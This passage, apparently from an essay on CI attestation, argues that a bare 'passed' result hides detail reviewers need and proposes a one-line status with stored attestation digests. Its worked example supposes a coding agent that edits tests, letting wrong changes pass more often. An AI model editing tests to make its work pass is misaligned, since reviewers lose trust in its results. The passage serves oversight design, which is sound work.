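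A report that says only "passed" omits details that could help a reviewer decide which changes to read. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, leaving the tests alone in half of them and editing the tests in the other half. In each half, 70% of the changes are correct, and correct changes pass 95% of the time. Wrong changes pass 10% of the time when the tests are intact and 40% of the time when the agent has edited them. A passing change is then correct 95.7% of the time in the first half and 84.7% in the second, but a reviewer who sees only "passed" has to use the overall rate of 89.9%. Of the 75 wrong changes that pass, 60 come with edited tests. A reviewer with time for only half of the changes should therefore read the ones with edited tests, but can't identify them from "passed" alone.

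Short summaries are useful because few people want to read a full attestation for every commit. SLSA levels reduce a complicated subject to a single number, but they are still informative because a reader who sees "Build Level 3" can look up its published definition and learn what the platform had to do. The label "passed" has no such definition unless the organization using it writes one.

The shop's gate could instead print one short line, such as "approved signer; 214 of 214 expected tests; attempt 1; one test edited; request not compared". It should also store the attestation's digest and the version of the policy it applied, so an auditor can retrieve the details. A program can produce every part of that line by comparing fields. A reader who sees "request not compared" knows that somebody still has to look at the owner's sentence, and can start with the edited test.
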